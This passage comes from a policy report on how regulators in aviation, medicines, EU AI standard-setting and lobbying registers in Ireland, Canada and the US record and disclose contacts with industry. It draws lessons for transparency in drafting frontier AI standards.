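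The main open body is the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Charter of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee*, as amended in June 2025, allows up to 30 members, including passenger groups and unions as well as manufacturers. The committee meets about three times a year. The department estimated that it would cost $302,000 a year, with about two full-time staff, so an open committee need not be expensive.

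The committee's working groups can still do much of the detailed work in private, because they don't have to open their meetings or publish their papers. The full committee must then debate a group's recommendations in public, and the FAA manual warns it not to "rubber stamp" them. The committee's independence also depends on who appoints its members. A September notice in the Federal Register (2025) sought new members. AviationPros' *How Aviation Professionals Can Maintain Public Engagement When Executive Agencies Disengage* (2026) complains that the FAA ended advisory committee appointments, including that of the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), a trade group.

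The FAA's treatment of confidential data has a serious loophole. Its staff may view and discuss a company's sensitive data during a committee meeting. The data is open to freedom of information requests only if staff take it away, and the manual advises removing secrets before they do. Officials could therefore rely on evidence that outsiders cannot request. The FCC's rule on documents shown to staff avoids this problem. For AI, the contact record should at least list each document and the point it was meant to support, even when the contents stay secret.

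Companies also talk to the FAA outside committees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Oral Communications with the Public During Rulemaking* (2014) defines these contacts as any communication about a specific rulemaking between the FAA and someone outside government. According to a letter from ARSA (2024) to the FAA, the department's guidance is that staff shouldn't discuss or negotiate the substance of a rule privately, but if they do, either side must put a memo in the public file. The memo gives the basic details of the meeting and summarizes the issues.

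The procedure for rules on the use of airspace is stricter once the public comment period has closed. According to the FAA's *Chapter 2. Rulemaking/Nonrulemaking Airspace Cases*, officials must announce any later meeting in the Federal Register and consider reopening the comment period. They must also file a summary of any informal conversation that someone could see as influencing the rule, along with copies of any papers handed out.

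The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA) argues that FAA leaders have misread instructions for recording private contacts as a ban on having them. ARSA is not neutral, because it wants more access to officials, but its complaint is still a useful warning for anyone drafting AI disclosure rules. A rule should state plainly that officials may have private contacts as long as they record them.

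### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 with the help of Boeing employees it had authorised to check compliance on its behalf. It delegates this work because it doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of every design.

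In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transport committee published its final report on the crashes. It found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function could require more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Nobody outside the company needed to be involved, so even a complete log of the FAA's meetings with Boeing would not have revealed the plan.

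In March 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual for airline pilots, and it agreed. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know that Boeing had expanded the system to work at much lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. A contact record would have shown the request, but it couldn't have shown what Boeing hadn't told the FAA.

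Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information and by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

The same problem is likely in AI, because developers run many of the tests on their own models. If a standard lets a developer decide whether its model has crossed a danger threshold, the most important conversation may be between its safety researchers and the managers who want to release the model. The only possible checks on that conversation are outside testing, whistleblower protection and duties to report test results.

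Contact records can still show how a government came to delegate the work. In October 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back tasks it had delegated. The New York Times later reported that Boeing had pushed for the law. It came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows that companies lobby over who checks safety as well as over the safety requirements. Contact records should therefore include any request by an AI developer that officials accept its own test results in place of independent tests.

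### Medicines: one draft for everyone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes meetings about rules from meetings about products more sharply than the NRC does. While a company is developing a drug, the FDA generally keeps its meetings with the company secret, and it often can't confirm that an application exists. It sends the company official minutes after formal meetings. If it approves a new drug, possibly years after the meetings, it publishes much of its review file, which can include those minutes.

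The file omits any contact that staff didn't record. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, on disputed evidence. Staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. The investigators couldn't establish the full number because the FDA hadn't properly documented its informal contacts.

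FDA regulations let the agency give a draft rule to someone outside the executive branch only if it makes the draft available to everyone through a notice in the Federal Register. If the White House had followed that practice with the American AI framework in July 2026, advocacy groups and smaller developers could have read the draft when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did, and answered the companies' edits.

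The FDA also consults the public on guidance that isn't binding. It can take early advice from companies, but it normally has to publish a draft of any major guidance and invite comments before finishing it. A government can therefore hold a public consultation on a voluntary AI framework without making it binding.

FDA regulations also require senior officials to list their significant meetings with outsiders on a weekly public calendar. Each entry gives the date, the people and the subject. Listing phone calls is optional. The entries contain similar information to a British return, but the calendar appears far sooner.

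The FDA's advisory committees work under the same open-meetings law as the FAA's. They usually discuss particular products and hear evidence from both the company and FDA staff. The FDA publishes the briefing papers beforehand and sets aside at least an hour for the public to speak. The committees' advice isn't binding, but the public can see when the agency rejects it. In November 2020, none of the advisers thought it reasonable to treat a key trial as primary evidence that aducanumab worked, and the FDA approved the drug seven months later.

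As with other advisory groups, officials can avoid the law by asking for individual opinions. In July 2025 the FDA convened an expert panel on hormone treatment for menopause without using an advisory committee. The public could watch online, but the legal requirement for balanced membership didn't apply.

### The user-fee minutes

Drug company fees cover most of the cost of the FDA's work on human medicines. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate the size of the fees and a letter of commitments, in which the FDA promises to meet deadlines and follow certain procedures when it reviews drugs. The letter affects how long reviewers have to study the evidence, but it isn't a safety standard. This negotiation is more like the drafting of the AI framework than any other arrangement in these three industries, because regulated companies help settle the terms of their own review in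 closed meetings and the result isn't an ordinary regulation.

By contrast, Congress regulates this negotiation. The FDA must hold a public meeting and collect comments before the talks begin, and must meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month during them. Those groups don't join the talks with industry, but they can respond regularly while the text can still change. Afterwards, the FDA publishes the proposed package and takes comments before sending it to Congress.

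The law also requires the FDA to publish minutes of every negotiating meeting with industry. When Congress introduced this duty in 2007, the FDA could wait to publish them until it was ready to send its recommendations to Congress. It must now publish them within 30 days of each meeting. The minutes must set out any substantive proposal from either side, any significant disagreement and how the two sides resolved it.

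In practice, the minutes of meetings between the FDA and industry name the people present and summarise each topic in a few sentences or paragraphs. A reader can often tell whether a proposal came from the FDA or the industry, and can follow it from one meeting to the next. It is much harder to tell which company wanted the proposal, because trade associations negotiate for their members and the minutes usually describe "industry" as a single party. The summaries also leave out most of the argument. An AI agency could copy the legal requirement and also require the minutes to name the company behind each proposal and attach the company's suggested wording.

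The FDA's 30-day deadline works for a negotiation that lasts many months but is too slow for a 60-day drafting window. An AI rule could combine the FDA's rules on what to disclose with the FCC's deadline of two working days.

### European advice before an application

Before companies apply to sell a medicine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises them on how to design their trials. This advice can spare patients a badly designed trial, but it can also create a conflict of interest, because an expert who told a company what evidence to collect may later have to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

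The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2017 into the advice that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives companies while they develop medicines. She closed it in July 2019 with suggestions for improvement. She asked the EMA to keep the experts who advise a company separate, as far as possible, from those who later assess its medicine, and to publish more about the advice once the medicine was authorised. She accepted that a company needs some secrecy while it is developing a product.

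Government AI testers face a similar conflict when they help a developer improve its safeguards and then judge whether those safeguards are adequate. The risk grows if the same specialists also help write the standard, because they may come to treat the methods they recommended to one developer as right for all developers. Publishing each drafting team member's organisation, post and the developers they have advised would let outsiders check for this conflict.

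### What an AI rule can borrow

The table compares the main procedures. All except the EMA's advice can cover general rules or procedures, although FDA advisory committees mostly consider individual products.

| Process | Notice | Attendance | Minutes | Lag | Closed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff meeting | Normally 10 days | Staff, companies or groups, and the public | Summary and list of participants | No deadline | For secrets, but also for preliminary information; most still need a notice |
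| FAA rulemaking committee | None | Members the FAA selects | Not required, but the final report records dissent | Report ideally within 90 days of receipt | Normally all |
| FAA advisory committee | 15 days | Balanced membership, and the public | Required | Up to 90 days to certify | For secrets; working groups can also meet privately |
| FDA advisory committee | 15 days | Expert members, the company, FDA staff and the public | Required | Up to 90 days to certify | For trade secrets and other legal grounds |
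| FDA user-fee negotiation | Public meeting before talks begin | FDA and industry; patient and consumer groups meet the FDA separately | Proposals, disagreements and outcomes | 30 days | All meetings with industry |
| EMA advice on a medicine | None | The company and EMA experts | Not public; some details follow authorisation | Often years | All |

Some of these features depend on the regulator's power to license a product. A reactor designer will explain its design at a public meeting because the reactor can't operate without the NRC's approval. Approving a drug gives the FDA a natural point at which to publish its review file, and a company that wants to sell the drug has to accept publication. Formal hearings with a ban on private contacts also require a decision for the parties to contest.

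Frontier AI mostly lacks a regulator that must approve each product before release. The American framework is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes public questioning can decline to submit its model. The EU's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but it doesn't approve models before release. An agency that wants to disclose its meetings about a particular model would have to agree on terms with the developer in advance or get a new legal power. It could publish a reviewed version of the records when the model is released, since there is no approval decision to publish them with.

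Contacts about the standard itself don't have this problem, because developers seek them to influence the text. A government can therefore make disclosure a condition of taking part, whether or not it licenses models. It can require notice of meetings, minutes that record proposals, and that a draft shown to one company goes to everyone. A developer could still refuse, and officials might lose useful evidence, but the developer would give up its chance to shape a standard that its competitors were helping to write.

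A conversation about a model can turn into one about the standard. The NRC instructs its staff that if an informal talk with a company reaches technical details that could affect a decision, they should tell the company to continue at a formal meeting. AI testers could likewise discuss a model's results with its developer in confidence, but stop the discussion and arrange a recorded meeting with the drafting team once the developer argued that the results justified a different threshold.

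## Expert-drafted codes and standards committees in the European Union

American nuclear and medicines officials write their own rules, so records of their meetings capture much of the outside influence on the text. But the European Union has people outside government draft many of its AI rules. Thirteen appointed experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to frontier models. A joint committee of two private standards bodies, JTC 21, is writing the harmonised standards. Its current work concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, but under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) such standards can cover general-purpose models too.

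### Three public drafts and a closed last round

The European Commission's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the opening online meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). The Office chose independent experts from among the volunteers to chair four working groups and write the text.

Participants discussed each draft in online meetings and could send written comments within two weeks. Companies that provide general-purpose models attended these meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

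| Stage | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, July to October 2024 | The call for participants and the chairs' names | A full list of individual participants |
| Three drafts, November 2024 to March 2025 | Each draft and a timetable of meetings | Minutes of the provider workshops; participants' written comments |
| Last round, April to July 2025 | The final text, on 10 July | Any version between the third draft and the final text |

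The drafts made the code much easier to follow than the unpublished American framework, because anyone could compare one draft with the next and see which duties had become weaker. But the process became less open over time. The second draft came five weeks after the first, the third came twelve weeks later, and the final text came four months after that.

### The charge of privileged access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies had structural advantages throughout the drafting. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers.

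The provider workshops are its main evidence. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the ordinary meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office usually considered the ten with the most votes. People who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials at that workshop told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

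The AI Office had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with the other participants, but sources told the investigators that it never did.

Most of this testimony comes from campaigners and authors' representatives, some of them anonymous. They are good witnesses to how their own meetings went, but they weren't in the provider workshops and can't say what the companies asked for there, which the missing minutes might have shown.

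Google and Microsoft each sent member states a lobbying paper in which they asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The drafters made the change in the third draft. The final code requires every provider of the most powerful models to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, though providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

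The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The companies' legal argument that the draft went beyond the AI Act may have persuaded the chairs, or the chairs may have reached that view on their own. The copies the investigators saw had gone to governments, and no public record shows whether the chairs received the same request.

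Some of the pressure on the drafters was public. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code, and a voluntary code has little effect if the main companies refuse to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google eventually signed. A contact record could show which clauses the companies named as conditions for signing, but it can't measure how much the drafters conceded to get those signatures.

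### The Commission's reply

In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet reported for Euronews that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to take part, through the same channels. His second claim is wrong by the Commission's own account, because its web page describes the provider workshops as an addition to the ordinary meetings.

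The page's better defence is that providers were the code's "main addressees". They would have to carry it out, and they knew which tests were practical. The AI Act supports this view, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission included groups it did not have to and gave developers direct access. But Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

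Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the drafting process transparent and inclusive but notes complaints that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. It suggests that the AI Office help produce a public report on the lessons learned, including which meetings should be open and which closed.

All this justifies holding separate workshops with developers, but not keeping the minutes from everyone else. Although a company may well speak more freely about its tests in a closed session, the AI Office could have shared minutes that left out the sensitive details and still recorded which clauses each company wanted changed. Other participants could then have responded to those requests in their written comments.

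The last round is harder to defend. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 30 June 2025) claims that the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI policy. Their opinion piece offers no documents to support the claim. If they are right, the companies could comment on wording that nobody else had seen, when the last public draft was 16 weeks old. The American rule that the FDA follows, under which a draft shown to one outsider goes to everyone, would have prevented that.

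### The hired consultants

The AI Office also paid a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. In May 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the contract, alleging conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and works with several model providers. CEPS's corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

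Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democratic legitimacy. How serious a problem depends on what the consortium did. Insiders said that it mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. Thirteen drafters can't read everything that 1,000 participants send them with equal care, so whoever writes the summaries affects which arguments they notice. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted a summary, but anyone could have checked if the AI Office had published the comments next to the summaries.

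### How JTC 21 writes a harmonised standard

JTC 21 is more closed. Its parent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They set up the committee in June 2021, and the Commission asked them in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules. A standard goes through these steps:

1. Experts whom the national bodies have appointed draft it in working groups.
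2. The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body.
3. The national bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of compliance.
5. Member states and the European Parliament can object.

Outsiders therefore get a draft to comment on, as they usually do with the FAA's closed committees. But by then the experts have settled most of the wording, and a reader can't tell from the draft who argued for what.

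The work is also running late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), that let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and let the two bodies publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote. Because this group is smaller and works faster, it is more important to know who is in it. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act itself, citing the delay to the standards.

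### Why the committee is closed

JTC 21 keeps minutes and a list of members. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), they are on a members-only online platform and are not public for data protection and copyright reasons. Anyone interested can apply to a national standards body, join the work and read them.

In February 2026 the European Commission gave a fuller account in a reply to the Ombudsman, with an annex from the standards bodies. Under the bodies' internal rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. Experts assign the rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards, so free drafts could reduce their sales. Under a code of conduct, participants should also not reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, unless they have consent or the official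 minutes include it.

Lost sales are a serious concern for near-final drafts, since few companies would pay for a text they could download, but not much of a reason to withhold an agenda or a list of employers, which are not sold. Data protection is a reason to leave out individuals' names, but a list could still show that a working group had four experts from Microsoft and one from a trade union. The offer to join is of limited use to small groups because taking part requires time and money. Anyone who does join has to follow the same confidentiality rules.

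CEN and CENELEC point out that they have told the public more about this committee, JTC 21, than about their others. It has a website and a LinkedIn group, and its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reached its twelfth edition that December. These help people follow the timetable and learn how to take part, but they do not replace minutes. The newsletter also carries a disclaimer that it does not give the official position of any of the bodies it covers.

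### Who sits on it, and what officials do there

Without a public list, basic facts about the membership are in dispute. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, noted that Corporate Europe Observatory had identified 143 members, 55% of whom represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). It put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%. The Commission replied that more than 200 experts were registered, but agreed that industry was in the majority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts over 1,000 contributors, perhaps because it includes people who work through the national bodies.

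A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025. This and the earlier statement could both be true if the membership changed, or if the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independents. The public can't check because the results are on the members' platform.

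The Commission pays for some of the weaker groups to take part. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for all their standards work and not only AI. The trade union body leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and an association of small businesses runs Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. Funding a seat puts someone in the room who can object before the group agrees on a text, which publishing minutes can't do.

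Seven Commission staff also attend as registered observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn when a text is unlikely to pass the Commission's final check, but they don't write it. Because they can predict whether the Commission will accept a clause, they have a lot of influence over it. If a developer's engineer and an AI Office official discuss a clause at one of these meetings, the discussion doesn't appear in any public register.

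### The Ombudsman's case on AI standards

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the committee's Working Group 2. In August the Commission replied that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The list on the platform gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

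The Commission's answer about the minutes is odd, because five AI Office officials have logins to the committee's folders, and the Commission had said in January that the committee uploads its minutes to the platform. EU law on access to documents covers only those an institution holds. If officials read minutes on another organisation's website without saving a copy, the institution can say it holds none. The campaigners could have asked the Commission to review its answer but did not, so this argument was never tested. A disclosure rule could close the gap by requiring officials who attend a drafting meeting to file its agenda and minutes with their own department.

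The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for the expert groups that advise it on policy: published affiliations, public minutes and working documents, balanced membership, and consultants who name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations.

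Anjinho particularly challenged the Commission's statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice described harmonised standards as subject to the Commission's detailed monitoring. The Commission changed its emphasis in its reply of February 2026, accepting a central role before, during and after drafting but insisting that it could not interfere in technical content.

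The legal dispute depends on another judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024). Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court ruled that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

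The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, agendas and minutes are not law and the judgment does not cover them. It also says it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The first argument is a fair reading of what the Court decided, but the second goes too far, because there could be a public interest in seeing how a rule was made even if this judgment didn't create it. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman observed that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

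The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups. It argued that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to the committee would shut out anyone employed by an AI provider and lose their knowledge. That is a reason not to copy the rule, but not a reason to refuse the requests to publish affiliations and make consultants name their clients, which would exclude nobody. The expert-group rules require a declaration of interests from people appointed as independent individuals, and they have a separate category for organisations that openly represent an interest.

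Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which it does not have to follow.

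*Horizon Scanner* (2026), a December briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Official Journal has cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. On the Commission's own argument, the standard is now part of EU law. It came from Working Group 2, whose minutes the campaigners had requested 18 months earlier. Although the public now has a right to read the standard, there is still no established right to learn how the experts agreed on it.

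### The Commission's own meetings

The Commission is more open about its own meetings with lobbyists. Two decisions that took effect in January 2025 extended the duty to publish these meetings from about 400 senior people to about 1,500, including all managers down to heads of unit. Those covered may meet only organisations on the EU's lobbying register, and they must publish the basic details and minutes of each meeting within two weeks.

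This is better than the British system in the rank of officials covered, the content disclosed and the speed of disclosure. If the American framework had followed a two-week rule, outsiders would have learned of every meeting held up to 18 July before the drafting window closed on 1 August. They would have had 14 days to respond to anything said by 4 July.

The rule fits the EU's way of drafting less well. AI Office staff who observe JTC 21 do not have to publish anything unless they are managers. The 13 experts who wrote the code weren't Commission managers either, so a developer could send one of them a marked-up clause without creating any entry. When a government has outsiders draft a code or standard, its disclosure rule should treat them as officials until the drafting ends.

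Both decisions also contain a broad exemption. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry into transparency of Commission's 'reality checks' with stakeholders* (2026), they exclude meetings where outsiders respond to a direct and specific request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. The Commission relies on this exemption for "reality checks", a new kind of meeting in which it asks organisations it chooses what problems they have applying EU rules. A civil society group complained, arguing that transparency should cover every stage of decision-making. Ombudswoman Anjinho has asked how the Commission stops these meetings from turning into general consultations, how it prevents business from dominating them, and how civil society can find out in time what was said. She also requested a list of all reality checks held in 2025 and 2026, and set a deadline of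 18 September 2026 for a reply.

The exemption makes sense for a simple factual question. For frontier AI, it could exempt most of the meetings that matter, because officials constantly need facts that only developers have. Suppose the AI Office asks a company how long a safety test takes. The company's answer, five weeks, is information. If it adds that the code should therefore require the test only once a year, it is lobbying, and it may well do both in the same sentence. Officials can't know which kind of meeting they had until it is over, so the duty to publish should depend on whether anyone discussed what the text should say.

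Text messages are another weak point in disclosure. The European Ombudsman's *EO express 02/2026* (2026) reports that Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission handled a request for a text message its president had received from the president of France. She asked the Commission to keep all text messages between national leaders and commissioners. A national leader can raise a company's objection with the Commission without the company appearing in the register.

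### National ministries

National governments can influence these texts at several points. Their representatives on the AI Board follow the drafting of the code and assess the result, and they can object to a harmonised standard. Google and Microsoft therefore sent their papers on the code to member states. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, sent one to the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy and called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

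Much less is public about national governments' contacts with technology companies than about the Commission's. Vidal and Nasir Muftić spent more than a year asking seven European governments, including Britain's, for records of their meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI (Vidal 2025). Ireland redacted passages to protect companies' commercial interests. Germany's Chancellery said that answering would take extensive effort and might involve fees. Spain's economy ministry refused to release any minutes because it regarded them as internal notes. Some of the documents they received were redacted except for a few words.

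Germany's lobby register fills part of this gap by requiring lobbyists to publish their position papers. Elsewhere, outsiders depend on what the ministry wrote down. Denmark's digital ministry confirmed that it had met the companies but said that nobody had taken minutes. An appeal can overturn a refusal or remove a redaction, but it can't produce a record that was never made, so a rule that officials must publish their contacts also has to require them to keep records.

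## Reports by lobbyists and the tracing of their influence on a text

Where officials take no minutes, as in Denmark's digital ministry, a lobbyist's report may be the only record of a meeting. Ireland and Canada require lobbyists to file such reports. The reports can reveal contacts missing from officials' diaries. Read alongside successive drafts, they can also help show how a contact changed the text, although this is much harder to establish.

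### Ireland: what the lobbyist wanted

Under Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015, communications, including emails and meetings, count as lobbying if they meet three conditions, which the Standards in Public Office Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying Annual Report 2025* sets out. The lobbyist must be an employer with more than ten staff, a representative or campaigning body with at least one employee, or someone paid to lobby for either. The subject must be a "relevant matter", such as a policy, a law or a public contract. The person lobbied must be a designated official, such as a minister, member of parliament, special adviser or senior civil servant.

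In Ireland, registered lobbyists must file a return three times a year, within 21 days of the end of April, August and December, even if they have nothing to report. Each return names the officials lobbied, the subject and the result the lobbyist sought. British returns don't have to state the result sought, and their descriptions of a meeting's purpose averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, according to Transparency International UK.

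The Act excludes matters "of a technical nature only". An AI developer could describe a change to a testing threshold that way, even if the change decided which models had to be tested. The Act also exempts discussions inside official advisory groups that follow a published transparency code, and it doesn't cover contacts with junior specialists.

Lobbyists filed 14,337 returns for 2025. The commission checked all of them and asked for more information 795 times. It issued 469 fixed fines of €200 for late returns and sent 148 notices threatening prosecution. It started no new prosecutions, since most people comply once it contacts them. A court can fine a late filer up to €2,500. The maximum penalty for failing to register or deliberately giving false information is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Since June 2024, anyone who tries to evade the Act can also face a penalty of up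 to €25,000 and a two-year ban from the register.

These figures mostly describe people who had already registered. To find the others, the commission relies on news reports, social media, tip-offs and the register itself. It had three investigations into possible unreported lobbying open throughout 2025.

### Canada: one report per conversation

By the 15th of each month, Canadian lobbyists must report every prearranged conversation they had with a senior official the month before. They filed a record 39,879 reports in the year to March 2026, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Canada's rules also cover ministers' political staff, whose meetings with companies don't appear in British returns. Chiefs of staff appeared in 3,609 of the Canadian reports. But lobbyists don't have to report emails, unplanned calls or marked-up drafts,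 so the rules would not have required disclosure of the edits that three developers reportedly sent the White House in July 2026.

Consultants must register for every client. A company or advocacy group must register once its staff together spend eight hours lobbying in any four weeks. Until January 2026 the threshold was 32 hours, so an AI company's staff could spend almost four working days lobbying in that period without registering. By early May, 211 new organisations had joined the register, though some may have joined for other reasons.

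Lobbyists filed 2,037 of the year's reports late, or 5.5% by the office's count. About two-thirds of these were at most 15 days late. Breaking the law can in theory lead to a fine of C$200,000 and two years in prison, but the commissioner can't impose fines herself and has to refer suspected offences to the police. In 2025-26 the police returned three files without laying charges. A man they charged in March 2024, more than three years after the commissioner's referral, is still awaiting trial.

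The campaign group Democracy Watch calculates that the commissioner neither named nor penalised 895 of the 912 lobbyists she caught breaking the rules. She says she investigates late filings only when needed to ensure future compliance. She has also asked parliament for the power to impose fines and temporary lobbying bans, so she and her critics agree that the present penalties are too weak.

Each month, Canada's Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying also takes a 5% sample of lobbyists' reports and asks the officials named in them whether the details are right. It checked 1,833 reports in 2025-26 and found mistakes in 191. In 53 cases the official asked to confirm the report had not attended the meeting, and in 33 the lobbyist had left out an official who should have been listed. The check requires few resources and is worth copying. However, the office samples only filed reports, so it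 can't find unreported meetings.

### The American quarterly report

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a report every quarter for each client, due 20 days after the quarter ends (Gross, 2025). The report lists the client, the lobbyists, general issue codes, the houses of Congress and federal agencies they lobbied, and the money involved, but not the dates of meetings or the names of officials. A reader can learn that a developer lobbied the Commerce Department about AI between April and June, but not how many times.

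Many of the people whose meetings would be most useful to know about don't count as lobbyists. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief scientist who flies to Washington once a month to argue about a testing standard falls well below the 20% threshold.

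The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviews a sample of lobbying reports each year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could produce documents to support each main element in at least 80% of reports. For the agencies listed, the estimate was 81%, with a margin of error of up to 14 points. The law doesn't require GAO to look for unregistered lobbyists or for lobbying omitted from reports. Federal prosecutors had received 12,391 referrals about missing lobbying and political contribution reports for 2016 to 2025, and the lobbyists had since complied in about 46% of those cases. The prosecutors reported no civil or criminal enforcement action in 2025.

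The table compares the three systems. Its last row uses the fictional meeting of 9 June 2026 between Larkfield AI and the officials drafting a testing standard, and assumes that each country's rules cover both Larkfield and the officials.

| | Ireland | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lobbyist reports | Four months of lobbying | Each conversation arranged in advance | Three months of lobbying for one client |
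| Officials named | Yes | Yes | No, only the agency or house of Congress |
| Date of each meeting | No | Yes | No |
| Result sought | Yes | No | No |
| Larkfield's report due | 21 September | 15 July | 20 July |

Only the Canadian report would have disclosed the meeting itself before the American framework's drafting window closed on 1 August. The Irish report would have included more detail about what Larkfield wanted. A rule for AI standards could require lobbyists to report the date of the meeting, as in Canada, and the result they sought, as in Ireland, with a shorter deadline than either country sets.

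### Matching the two lists

Suppose officials drafting a standard log 40 contacts with outsiders, lobbyists report 50 for the same period, and 32 appear on both lists. The public then knows of 58 separate contacts (40 + 50 − 32). Of these, 18 appear only in the lobbyists' reports and eight only in the officials' log.

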